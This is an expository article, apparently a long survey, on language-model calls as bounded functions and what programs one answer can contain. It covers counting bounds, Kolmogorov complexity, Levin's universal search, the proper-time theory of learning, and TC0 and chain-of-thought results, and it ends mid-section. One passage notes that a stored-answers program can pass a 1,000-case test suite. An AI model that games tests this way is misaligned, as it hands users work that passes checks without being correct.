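# Language models as functions with bounded input, output and running time, and the programs they can produce

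## One model call as a function on strings of bounded length

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. Developers train it on large collections of writing and then use it to produce answers one token at a time. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the character "z" and the word "cat" as examples of tokens. Longer words split into several tokens, and for Google's Gemini models a token is about four characters. The set of all tokens a model uses, called its vocabulary, is finite.

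A call consists of one prompt and the complete answer to it. Developers cap the length of both, and the model does a limited amount of work for each token. A call can therefore be described mathematically as a function that takes a string of bounded length and returns a string of bounded length after a bounded number of steps. This description leaves out most of what people discuss about language models, such as what they have learned and whether their answers are true. But it allows proofs about which programs a single answer can contain, what those programs could do when run, and how much more a procedure can do if it makes many calls and keeps text between them.

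Published results in this field can seem to contradict each other because they concern different objects, and much of the disagreement goes away once the object is defined exactly. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that a language model with a finite window and nothing else attached is equivalent to a finite-state machine, the weakest class in the usual hierarchy of abstract machines. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, argue that models of the same kind can simulate any algorithm on any input if they are combined with a string of stored text that may grow without limit and is fed to the model one stretch at a time.

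### From the network to the function

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a language model in use as a triple (T, D, C).

T is the trained network. It takes a string of exactly N tokens, where N is the size of the context window, and returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary being the next one. One such evaluation is called a forward pass. The network's weights, N, and the precision (the number of bits used for each internal number) are the same in every call. Most texts are shorter than N tokens, so filler tokens are added to bring them to that length. The same T can therefore handle every length up to N.

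D is the decoding rule, which picks one token from the probabilities in constant time. C is the context manager, ordinary code that stores text and selects which tokens enter the window next.

The three parts work in a loop. C begins with the prompt as its stored text r. At each step, it forms the content of the window, w, from r. The network and the decoding rule then yield the next token, y = D(T(w)), and C uses y to update r. If the prompt and answer fit into the window together, C only appends y to r and passes all of r back to the network. When the text outgrows the window, C has to leave some of it out, and how it does so changes what the whole system can compute.

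In practice, the decoding loop ends when the model produces a special stop token or the answer reaches a maximum length (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*).

Seen from outside, the whole loop is a single function F. Write Σ for the vocabulary and Σ^≤n for the set of all strings of at most n tokens. Then

F : Σ^≤n → Σ^≤m,

where n is the longest prompt that the service accepts and m is the output limit. The third limit, t, concerns work. Because the window and the precision are fixed, a forward pass together with the choice and storage of one token takes at most some constant number c of elementary operations. An answer has at most m tokens, so t = c · m operations are enough for any prompt. A hard question gets no larger allowance per token than an easy one. It can get more work only through a longer answer.

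The prompt and the answer share the window, because each new token is added to the text that the network reads at the next step. A prompt of p tokens leaves room for an answer of up to N − p + 1 tokens. The extra token fits because the network never has to read the last token of the answer. If N − p + 1 is less than m, the answer reaches the window's limit before it reaches the output limit.

F describes a call without tools. Many services let a model request a web search or run code, and then feed the result back into the window. Such a service is a multi-call procedure in which ordinary software does part of the computing. Cui and colleagues point out that if C may run arbitrary Python programs, the system can compute anything a computer can, whatever the network is like.

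### Temperature zero and random input

T returns probabilities, so F is a function in the strict sense only if D always picks the same token from the same probabilities. Greedy decoding does this by taking the most probable token. Users select it by setting the temperature, a number that controls how likely D is to pick less probable tokens, to zero. Schuurmans and colleagues assume a temperature of zero and also fix any remaining random seeds, the starting values for generating random numbers, so that the model becomes a deterministic function M from strings of N tokens to single tokens. Viriyasuthee also assumes a temperature of zero.

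Deployed models often sample from the probabilities instead, and users do not always control this. According to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on the technology site TecAdmin, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests to Claude Fable 5.2. Sampling still fits the description if F takes a string z of random bits as a second argument and returns the answer F(x, z). For each fixed z, this is a deterministic function of the prompt x, which is why Cui and colleagues can include sampling with a fixed seed among their decoding rules. Anything else that varies between two runs on the same prompt, such as the order in which parallel hardware adds numbers, can also go into z.

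Any limit that holds for every deterministic function on bounded strings therefore also holds for sampled answers. Sampling can change which answer the model returns, but the answer still has at most m tokens. "The model solves this problem in nine runs out of ten" then means that nine tenths of the strings z lead to a correct answer.

### A case small enough to write out

Take a vocabulary of two symbols, 0 and 1, with prompts of exactly three symbols and answers of exactly two, so that no stop token is necessary. There are 2^3 = 8 prompts and 2^2 = 4 answers. A function assigns one of the four answers to each of the eight prompts, which gives 4^8 = 65,536 possible functions. One of them counts the ones in the prompt and writes the count in binary:

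| Prompt | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 00 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The table completely specifies F, so two networks with the same table compute the same function, even if one adds up the ones and the other stores the eight cases.

Producing the answer symbol by symbol does not rule out any of the 65,536 functions. The first forward pass takes the three-symbol prompt as input, and the second takes the prompt plus the first symbol of the answer. Under greedy decoding, the network therefore defines a table of next symbols with 8 + 16 = 24 entries, which can be filled in 2^24 ways. Each prompt leads to only one first symbol, so only eight of the sixteen entries for four-symbol inputs are used. The other eight can take any value, so each of the 65,536 functions arises from 2^8 = 256 different tables.

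Allowing shorter strings changes only the counts, and each function is still a finite table. With prompts of zero to three symbols and answers of zero to two, there are 15 prompts and 7 answers, so there are 7^15 functions, about 4.7 trillion.

### Programs and the machines that run them

The answer to a prompt is often a program, which is a string that describes a computation. An interpreter is a machine, or another program, that takes such a string and carries out the computation. As with any output of F, m limits the program's length and t limits the work of writing it, but neither limits what happens when somebody runs it. For example, one line of Python can print the digit 1 until the computer is switched off.

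A finite-state machine is a machine whose whole memory is one of finitely many states. It reads its input symbol by symbol, and a fixed rule gives the next state from the current state and the symbol. Two states are enough to tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of ones. Counting the ones is beyond any finite-state machine, because every new count needs a new state. A model at temperature zero with a window of N tokens is a machine of this kind, with the possible contents of the window as its states. (With sampling, the same states form a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities.)

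A Turing machine's memory is an unlimited tape divided into cells. A head moves along the tape, reading and writing one cell at a time, and a finite set of rules determines each action from the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine can easily count ones by keeping a running count on the tape. Universal Turing machines are interpreters that can simulate any other Turing machine from a description on the tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function that a Turing machine can compute, some system in the class computes it too. Cui and colleagues point out that this definition requires each system to accept inputs of unlimited length.

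The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has complexity close to its own length. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, the same for every string, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. No algorithm computes the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but the length of any program that prints a given string and halts is an upper bound.

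### Fixed systems and scaling families

Computer scientists usually express the difficulty of a problem as how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. Counting the ones in a string, for instance, takes time proportional to the string's length.

Bounds on how running time grows with prompt length place no restriction on a single fixed F. "F runs in time proportional to the length of the prompt" means that some constant exists such that F never takes more than that constant times the length. F takes at most t steps on any prompt, so t serves as the constant. By the same argument, F runs in constant time, as does every finite table, however difficult the problem behind its entries. Turing proved that no machine can correctly decide for every program whether it ever stops. Restricted to programs of at most n tokens, however, this halting problem has a finite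 list of yes-or-no answers, and some function on bounded strings contains the whole correct list. For large n, nobody has a way to produce that list, but it exists, so Turing's theorem rules out no particular F. Only limits with specific numbers, such as a maximum number of tokens or steps, restrict a single call.

Growth becomes meaningful again when inputs may have any length, which can be arranged in two ways. In a fixed system, T, D and C stay the same, and the context manager feeds a long input through the same window piece by piece. In a scaling family, longer inputs get a different model, with a larger window or more precise internal numbers. Cui and colleagues argue that researchers have often confused the two. They survey fourteen works that claim Turing-completeness for Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, or that construct Transformers able to simulate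 Turing machines. All fourteen let the window grow, and only two keep the precision constant. On this reading, the proofs establish how large a model has to be for a computation of a given size, but they do not show that any one deployed model is Turing-complete.

Cui and colleagues use a comparison from circuit theory. A Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine decides a question in time t(n) on inputs of length n, then for each n there is a circuit of size at most proportional to t(n)^2 that decides it for inputs of that length. This result does not imply that any single circuit is a universal computer.

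A laptop also has finite memory, so it isn't Turing-complete by this strict standard either. Lewandowski and colleagues describe an ordinary computer as universal "within its available resources", and a defender of the looser usage could treat the window as another such resource. However, a laptop can take a larger disk without any change to its processor or program, while a larger window or higher precision gives a different T.

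How much this matters depends on the proof. If a single finite procedure generates every member of the family, that procedure behaves like a computer, although no individual member does. If the members may be unrelated to one another, the family is too powerful to model any computer, because a suitable table for each length would solve the halting problem. For deployed models, Cui and colleagues' objection seems right either way, since the user of a service has only one T.

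### The limits of models in late 2026

Developers publish figures for the context window and the output limit. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for four Claude models come from Anthropic's *Models overview*. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both released in November 2026, come from secondary sources, TecAdmin and AI Toolbox (2026) respectively.

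| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output limit (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1M | 128K | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128K | TecAdmin |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default | AI Toolbox |

The selected models are at or near the top. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, that month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The Gemini figures come from a secondary source, which is more credible because they match the figures in Google's *Gemini models* for the older Gemini 3 Pro.

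OpenAI also limits the prompt for GPT-6 Astra to 922,000 tokens. This limit and the output limit of 128,000 tokens add up to exactly the size of the window, so even the longest prompt leaves room for the longest answer. The four models in Anthropic's overview have the same limits, although their input prices range from $0.10 to $10 per million tokens. The limits n and m are evidently a poor guide to how good a model is.

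The output limit also depends partly on how a company offers the model. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a limit of 300,000 output tokens for batch requests to three older models, higher than the limit for ordinary calls to the same models. A proof based on m therefore applies to a model as a company offers it at a given time.

The numerical examples assume a vocabulary of 2^17 = 131,072 tokens and an output limit of 128,000 tokens. Seventeen bits identify one token, so an answer carries at most 128,000 × 17 = 2,176,000 bits, or 272 kB, and there are at most 2^2,176,000 possible answers. If the stop token belongs to the vocabulary, this count includes shorter answers, because each can be padded to full length with stop tokens and different answers remain different.

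At Google's rate of 60 to 80 English words per hundred tokens, the longest answer is between 77,000 and 102,000 words, about the length of a novel. It takes up about 512 kB as plain text, at roughly four characters per token, or 272 kB when stored as token numbers. The output limit is OpenAI's figure, but the vocabulary size is an assumption. Doubling the vocabulary would add only one bit per token to the stored token numbers, or 16 kB per answer. Changing the output limit has a larger effect, since the 272 kB would fall to 139 kB with a limit of 65,536 tokens and rise to about 638 kB with 300,000. Models that write out their reasoning before the answer may use part of the limit for it, which leaves less room for the visible answer.

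With prompts of up to 922,000 tokens, the table for F in the reference case has more than 2^15,674,000 rows, a number with about 4.7 million digits. No computer could store this table, so a network has to compute each entry when it receives the corresponding prompt. A network design with a trillion 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^16,000,000,000,000 different functions, one for each setting of the weights, whereas the number of conceivable tables is 2^2,176,000 raised to the power of the number of rows. Networks that a company could build can therefore compute almost none of the functions that respect the limits n and m, unlike in the toy case, where some choice of next symbols could produce any given table.

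## What the output limit proves about the programs one call can write

A similar count limits the answers one network can give. At temperature zero each prompt leads to one answer, so there cannot be more different answers than prompts. A prompt of 100 tokens carries at most 100 × 17 = 1,700 bits, so all prompts of this length select at most 2^1,700 of the 2^2,176,000 possible answers, or one in 2^2,174,300. This bound holds for any network with the same vocabulary and output limit, so training can change which answers these prompts lead to but cannot raise the number of different answers above 2^1,700.

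Allowing longer prompts lets a model produce more answers. If the prompt is "copy this" followed by a text, a model that copies without mistakes can return any text that fits within the output limit. That prompt is longer than the answer, but for most answers no working prompt is much shorter. Fewer than one in 131,000 possible answers can come from a prompt shorter than the output limit.

These counts include every string of tokens, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so the counts do not show how many useful programs have short prompts. *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) defines the quantity one would have to measure, which is the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes a given model produce a given text under deterministic decoding. Because the window is finite, trying every prompt would find it. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) notes that this is the only known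 method, but trying 2^1,700 prompts is infeasible.

Adding a few tokens to a prompt can still change the output greatly. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports a search for short strings that steer three language models of the time towards a chosen next token. Adding at most four tokens to the prompt made some of the least probable next tokens the most probable. The counting limit allows this, since four tokens carry 68 bits in the vocabulary assumed here and naming the next token takes only 17. The experiment concerned single output tokens, so it is weak evidence about programs of several thousand. For longer texts, Pass points out that adding a single token to the prompt can make a long answer vastly more probable, by a factor of 2^100 or more, much as a short key unlocks a long encrypted message. But one token can select among at most 131,072 such texts, and the rest of the information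 in them has to come from the network.

Sampling adds little to these numbers if we count only answers that come up at least 1% of the time. The probabilities of all answers to a given prompt add up to 1, so at most 1/p answers can have probability p or more, which is 100 answers when p is 1%. All 100-token prompts together therefore have at most 100 × 2^1,700 such answers, which is less than 2^1,707.

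Pass calculates how many random bits it takes to sample an improbable answer. The possible answers divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, each as long as its answer's probability. Sampling an answer means picking a random point on the line, one binary digit at a time, until the digits determine which stretch contains it. The shortest string of digits that forces an answer of probability p has at least log2(1/p) digits and fewer than log2(1/p) + 2. For an answer with one chance in a million, that string is 20 or 21 bits long. Prompt bits and random bits are interchangeable in this count, and an answer that needs few bits in total belongs to a very small set.

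### The complexity of one answer

Counting limits the set of answers as a whole. For an individual answer one can use its Kolmogorov complexity, K. The function F has a complexity too, K(F), the length of the shortest program that computes it. Now write a program that contains this description of F and the prompt x, applies F to x and prints the result. Besides the two main parts it needs some code to join them and about 2 log2|x| bits to mark where the prompt ends, where |x| is the prompt's length in bits. The program prints F(x) and halts, so

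K(F(x)) ≤ K(F) + |x| + 2 log2|x| + c,

where c depends only on the programming language. Even for the longest prompt the logarithmic term is under 50 bits. If the model samples, the random bits z go into the program as well and add their own length.

This bound is almost useless for a single answer. A model with 10^12 weights of 8 bits each takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, as much as 3.7 million full-length answers. A program that simply contains an answer's text and prints it is far smaller, never much longer than 2,176,000 bits. The complexity of the weights may be well below their size. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) cites work on heavily compressing trained networks. But the weights would have to shrink by a factor of about 3.7 million before the bound could restrict even one full-length answer.

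The bound becomes informative for someone who already has the model. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a model's token probabilities to encode texts. The negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to the length, in bits, of a code from which anyone with the same model, tokenizer and decoding procedure can restore the text. This length is an upper bound on the text's complexity, up to a constant that includes the size of the model. If the model writes a program once in a thousand runs, someone who has the model can specify that program in about ten bits. Without the model, the description also has to include the model itself, which takes a terabyte, so it is shorter to write out the program directly.

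### Everything a closed loop will ever write

Over many answers the cost of the model is paid only once, and the bound starts to matter. Consider a procedure that begins with a text x, calls F at temperature zero, stores every answer, and forms the next prompt by a fixed deterministic rule C. It has unlimited storage and receives nothing from outside. One program that contains F, C and x can replay the whole loop, and to print the first k answers it needs only the number k in addition:

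K(first k answers) ≤ K(F) + K(C) + |x| + 2 log2 k + small terms.

Each doubling of k adds two bits to the right-hand side, while the text doubles in length. After about 3.7 million full-length answers, the loop has written as many bits as the model contains. After 37 million, a program a tenth as long as the text can print all of it. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a single loop would take about 150 years to write 3.7 million answers, but a thousand loops under one deterministic program would take less than two months.

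Levin proved more general results of this kind. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) summarises them as showing that, under certain conditions, computation cannot keep producing algorithmic information that its inputs did not contain.

A closed loop need not run out of interesting things to write. A short program can print all the theorems of a formal system, and although this endless list has very low complexity, it includes theorems that no mathematician has proved. A loop that prints all strings in order will eventually print every program, including programs far more complex than the loop. But picking one string out of that list requires its position, and for most strings that number is as long as the string. The bound therefore applies to the complexity of the loop's whole output without further selection, and it doesn't limit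 how valuable any one item can be.

New randomness raises the bound because the random bits become part of the description. A sampled token can add up to 17 bits, but adds much less if one token has most of the probability. Outside data, such as user messages, new web pages or measurements, also raise the bound. A deterministic tool, such as a Python interpreter, a proof checker or a fixed set of tests, adds only its own code to the description. If the loop runs its programs in the interpreter and reads the results, those results add nothing further, however long the interpreter runs. Such tools reduce the computation the loop has to do itself, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

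Added complexity also has no value in itself. Pass imagines a proof of an Erdős conjecture with a long random string attached. The string adds almost its full length to the text's complexity but contributes nothing to the mathematics.

### What a program that fits can do

The output limit restricts which functions a program can compute if the program has to fit into one answer. A function from k input bits to one output bit has a truth table of 2^k bits, and a program can store this table and look up the entry it needs. For k = 21, the table has 2,097,152 bits, or 262 kB, which leaves nearly 10 kB of the 272 kB limit for the lookup code. Every function from 21 bits to one bit therefore has a program that fits into one answer.

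For k = 22 the table has 4,194,304 bits and no longer fits in one answer. No encoding can make every such table fit, because there are 2^4,194,304 functions on 22 bits and at most 2^2,176,000 answers. At most one function in 2^2,018,304 has a program that fits, whatever the programming language.

The threshold of 21 input bits assumes an interpreter that reads the token numbers directly. If the source code instead wrote the table in decimal digits, three to a token, each token would carry just under ten bits, and the largest arbitrary table would have 20 input bits. Changing the output limit also moves the threshold slowly, because each extra input bit doubles the table's size. With direct reading, a limit of 65,536 tokens gives 20 input bits and a limit of 300,000 gives 22.

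Few programmers ever need a function without any pattern. For functions with a pattern, a program's length indicates very little about what the program can do. For example, one line of code can check whether a string of any length contains an odd number of ones.

No computable function of a program's length gives an upper bound on how long it can run before halting. Let B(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most n bits takes when run without input. If a computable function f satisfied f(n) ≥ B(n) for every n, we could decide whether any such program of n bits halts by running it for f(n) steps, because a program still running after that would never halt. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Mathematicians call functions like B busy beaver functions, after a game that Tibor Radó proposed in 1962. They grow quickly even for small n.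 The rules of a Turing machine with five states and two symbols fit into about 46 bits, and the longest-running such machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps.

The longest finite running time of any program that fits into one answer is B(2,176,000). This is a definite number, but no general method exists for finding an upper bound on it. In practice, whoever runs the program decides when to stop it. Some theorists therefore use time-bounded complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a given number of steps.

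A short program can also solve tasks that much longer programs solve, provided that it has a checker, a procedure that recognises a correct solution. Levin's universal search, described in 1973, is such a program. In round i it runs every program of length ℓ up to i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps and passes any output to the checker. Short programs get the most time, and every program gets twice as much in each new round. If a program of ℓ bits solves the task in T steps, it finishes no later than the first round i for which i ≥ ℓ + log2 T. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, round i takes at most 2^i steps, so all the rounds up to that point take at most a constant times 2^ℓ · T steps, not counting the time for checking.

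Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, start from this bound, the best solver's time multiplied by 2 to the power of its length. The factor is the same for small and large instances of a task, but it is enormous. For a solver of 100 bits it is about 10^30, and for one of 10 kB it is 2^80,000. Still, the search program itself takes perhaps a page of code. If running time were free, one short answer would be enough to solve every task that has a checker and a solver of any length. (AIXItl, the computable version of Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, relies on a similar sweep through all programs up to a given length.)

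Achille and Soatto extend the result to any source of guesses. If a system draws its candidate programs from a probability distribution and divides its time sensibly among them, the factor 2^ℓ becomes one divided by the probability of drawing A. A language model can be that source. If it writes a working solver once in a thousand runs, the search takes about a thousand times the solver's running time, instead of 2^80,000 times. The earlier counting argument still applies, so at most a thousand programs can be that probable for a given prompt.

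Programs can also get much of their ability from data they read when they run. With the usual libraries, a few hundred lines of Python can define and train a Transformer. That is a few per cent of the output limit, yet with enough data and hardware the program can produce a terabyte of weights, 3.7 million times the size of the longest answer. This doesn't violate the description-length bound, because the weights are a function of the training program, the data and the random seed, and most of the information can come from the data. A program that generates its own data starts with much less information. For example, a program that learns chess by playing against itself starts from the rules and a seed, so its trained weights have low complexity even if there are billions of them and the program plays very well.

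A short description may exist without any learning program finding it. Shaw and colleagues set the weights of a Transformer by hand so that it solves an algorithmic task and has a very short description. Their training objective, which rewards short descriptions, favored this network, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

### Libraries, languages and the meaning of "short"

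Changing the programming language lengthens the shortest program for given data by at most the length of an interpreter. Shaw and colleagues note that this constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex, and it is far from negligible when an answer can be at most 272 kB. A Python interpreter takes up several megabytes, many times the longest answer, but none of it counts toward the output limit if the user has Python installed.

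Libraries have the same effect. Achille and Soatto use the example of the fast Fourier transform, a standard routine in signal processing. If many useful programs contain the same code for it, a language can give that code a name, which shortens every program that uses the name. Suppose the routine takes 2,000 bits and its name takes 17. A program that uses the routine once is then 1,983 bits shorter. Each bit saved halves the time of a universal search, so the search finds the program 2^1,983 times faster.

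No library can get around the counting argument. A library could contain the truth table of any one function on 22 bits, and a single line could then compute that function. But for any fixed language and set of libraries, at most 2^2,176,000 programs fit within the output limit. A library therefore changes which functions have short programs, but almost all functions on 22 bits still have no program that fits.

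The choice of programming language matters more once time and memory are limited. *From SLT to AIT*, a post from the AI company Goodfire, discusses universal machines that stop after a set number of steps or when they run out of memory. A program moved from one such machine to another grows by the length of a simulator and needs some extra time and memory, so a program that just fits within the first machine's limits may fail on the second. The post also discusses whether a neural network could count as another programming language, with its weights as the program, but doesn't prove it either way. This is probably not true of arbitrary network designs, and a proof for Transformers that write out their reasoning turned out to be harder than Goodfire had expected.

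Some recent work uses a language model as the reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) measures a program by its code length under a fixed model, given some context, instead of counting its symbols. By this measure, a long program in a familiar style can have a shorter code than a short program that contains an arbitrary constant. Pass treats the random bits used to sample an answer as the program, which gives a complexity that, unlike the ordinary kind, can be computed efficiently from the model's probabilities. The result depends on the model, so the same program can count as shorter under a new version. For ordinary program length, the proofs don't establish how short a program actual models can find, so this has to be tested.

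### Learning as saved time

Achille and Soatto base a theory of learning on universal search. If a reliable checker exists, brute force eventually solves every task that has a solution, so experience can shorten the search but cannot improve the final success rate. They conclude that time, more than the compression of past data, is the right measure of what a model has learned.

Running time needs a careful definition for systems that guess. Suppose the task is to find a string of n bits and no method is faster than trying them all. A program can guess the first k bits at random and search through the rest. The search then takes only 2^(n−k) steps, but the guess is right with probability 2^−k. Achille and Soatto divide the number of steps T in a successful run by the probability of that run and call the result proper time. In the example, proper time is 2^n for every k, so a lucky guess doesn't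 reduce it. They also show that a deterministic search with access to the system's probabilities reaches the solution after visiting a number of states at most about twice the proper time.

The central theorem gives the speed-up from training. If a solution h takes T steps and has probability 2^−ℓ, its proper time is 2^ℓ · T. If training on data D raises the probability to 2^−ℓ′, the proper time falls to 2^ℓ′ · T, so the speed-up is 2^(ℓ−ℓ′). The exponent is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. The same formula applies to prompts, so a hint with ten relevant bits can make a search about 1,024 times faster.

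T cancels out of this formula, so all the time saved comes from a shorter description. Each bit cut from the description halves the time, so within the theory there is little tradeoff between time and length. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once proper time is defined, so its significance depends on that definition. The definition suits systems that guess and check, but it is less clear that it captures the best a solver could do by other means. Universal solvers are optimal only up to a constant factor that does not depend on the instance, and the theory is about factors of this kind, such as 2^ℓ.

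Achille and Soatto also derive an upper bound on how much training data can speed up solving a new task. If one process q generates both the data and the task, the data can help only by revealing something about q. The logarithm of the speed-up is then at most K(q), the Kolmogorov complexity of q, so there is little to learn when q is simple. The derivation replaces the model's own code lengths with Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, and the bound fails for solvers that anyone could build.

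To construct a counterexample, let f be a function that is easy to compute but that nobody can invert faster than by trying all inputs. Suppose that f(x) equals the first 10,000 binary digits of π for some string x of 10,000 bits, and that the task is to find such an x. A program of a few thousand bits should be enough to find x by trying all strings in order, so a process that always prints this x has a complexity of a few thousand bits at most. Yet a solver that has x in its training data avoids a search of around 2^10,000 steps, which is far more than the ceiling allows. The ceiling does hold for a solver that starts from the universal prior, a distribution that favours strings with short programs, because such a solver would consider x fairly probable from the outset. But nobody can compute the universal prior. The example counts against the ceiling but supports the broader claim about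 time, because x saves vastly more work than its complexity would suggest.

The theory's numerical predictions are not yet reliable either. Achille and Soatto assume that in human writing, the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of n tokens grows as n^β, with β about 0.8 (Hilberg's law). From this they derive that the training data should grow as L^(1/(1−β)), where L is the length of the longest solution. With β = 0.8 that is L^5, or 10^20 tokens for solutions of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants. In their worked example they use L^1.25 instead and get about 100,000 tokens, which they call a clear underestimate for training from scratch. Companies train large models on trillions of tokens, which is between the two results.

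Pass tests the link between information and time in a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and twelve school mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem 64 times with a hint and 64 times without. The hint was the first step of a correct solution, placed at the start of the model's reasoning. The measure combined the probability of the correct answer at each point in the reasoning with the computation needed to reach that point.

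Pass measured the hint's value at three points in the distribution of runs, and for six of the twelve problems it was positive at all three. In five of those six, the hint made the correct answer less probable when the model had to answer immediately, and it helped only by reducing the amount of reasoning the model needed. This is to be expected if information is worth the time it saves. For the other six problems, the hint's effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. In classical theory, a program can ignore useless information with a small fixed overhead, but a language model may be unable to ignore a misleading hint. Pass uses the twelve problems and one small model only to illustrate the measure, and they are sufficient for that purpose.

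The two works also disagree about how to average over runs. For tasks with many successful routes, Achille and Soatto divide the time allowed by the total chance of success within it. Pass uses the median run instead, arguing that a few exceptionally lucky runs can dominate Achille and Soatto's figure and that estimating it may take exponentially many samples. The median seems more useful for someone who will run a model once or twice, but the chance of a rare success matters a great deal to a company that can run it a million times and keep the one success.

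Achille and Soatto warn that a model with unlimited computing power and no penalty for time gains nothing from learning. It could play chess by searching through every line of play, and they call such a system a savant. Their warning is correct in the limit, but brute force is impractical for most programs. A solution that takes 100 bits to specify requires about 10^30 guesses, so brute force can find the missing part of a solution only when that part is much shorter than 100 bits.

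The theory also assumes a checker that accepts only correct solutions, a restriction that Achille and Soatto call narrow. Programs seldom come with one. A suite of 1,000 tests with yes-or-no results will pass a program that just stores the 1,000 expected results. Such a program needs little more than 1,000 bits and takes almost no time to run. If the intended program is longer, a universal search will normally find the stored results first, and more computing time will not correct the error. The solver then needs experience to tell which passing program the user meant, so learning improves its accuracy as well as its speed.

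## What the time limit proves about a single call

A call has a time limit, t = c · m, as well as a limit on its length. Many theorems about this time limit concern the order of the operations as well as their number. A machine with enough processors can do a million additions at once, unless each addition needs the result of the one before.

### The depth of one forward pass

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token in the window. To compute a token's list, the Transformer combines the lists for that token and earlier ones from the layer below. This step is called attention. It then puts the result through a small fixed network. The lists within a layer don't depend on each other, so parallel hardware can compute them all together. A longer prompt makes the layers wider but adds no layers. In a network with 100 layers, information passes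 through at most 100 layers before the next token appears, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem by proving that a Transformer can solve only problems in the circuit class TC0 if its internal numbers have a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, for some fixed k. The circuits in the proof are also uniform, meaning that one simple procedure builds the circuit for every input length, so they cannot have a solution to the halting problem built in.

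Although TC0 circuits are shallow, they can multiply and sort numbers. They probably cannot solve every system of linear equations or decide for every grammar whether it generates a given string, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. General AI planning, which is also on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, is provably outside TC0 because it requires more memory than any problem in TC0.

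This theorem is about a scaling family, in which the window and the precision both grow with n, so it rules out nothing for a single F. Any finite table has a circuit of very small depth, with one AND gate for each row and an OR gate on top, although the number of gates is enormous. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that Transformers may solve the excluded problems easily when n is small.

How small it is has to be determined by experiment. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task in which order matters. The prompt lists n elements of the group A5, which can be pictured as the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself, and the model has to name the single rotation that results from performing them in order. Small Transformers that answered without writing any steps kept track of about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with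 eight.

A network can handle more than one rotation per layer by combining neighbours in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds of pairing cover a million rotations, so the circuit bound does not rule out that a network with a few dozen layers could track rotations across a whole window of today's size in one pass. If TC0 is smaller than the class of circuits with logarithmic depth, any fixed number of layers must fail at some length, but that length may be far longer than the window.

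### What written steps add

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Each token the model writes goes back into the window, so the next forward pass can start from the results of the last one. With 1,000 written tokens, a network of 100 layers can pass information through up to 100,000 layers.

Writing out steps helps only if the steps carry information. He et al. prove that any procedure with a constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit, and that filler tokens with fixed content widen the computation without deepening it. Small models that wrote down the running product of the rotations solved every length up to 128 without error. When He et al. replaced those steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 rotations.

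Another result from He and colleagues is weaker evidence for the theory. Models that wrote down only every k-th running product stayed at chance, which they take to show that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. The failure more likely comes from training, because a chain half as long also grows with the input, and a four-layer network that can track 30 rotations in one pass has enough depth to track two.

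Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a given number of steps adds. They built a Transformer that simulates a Turing machine, using one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up all past moves to get the head's position, then looks up the latest token that recorded a symbol written there.

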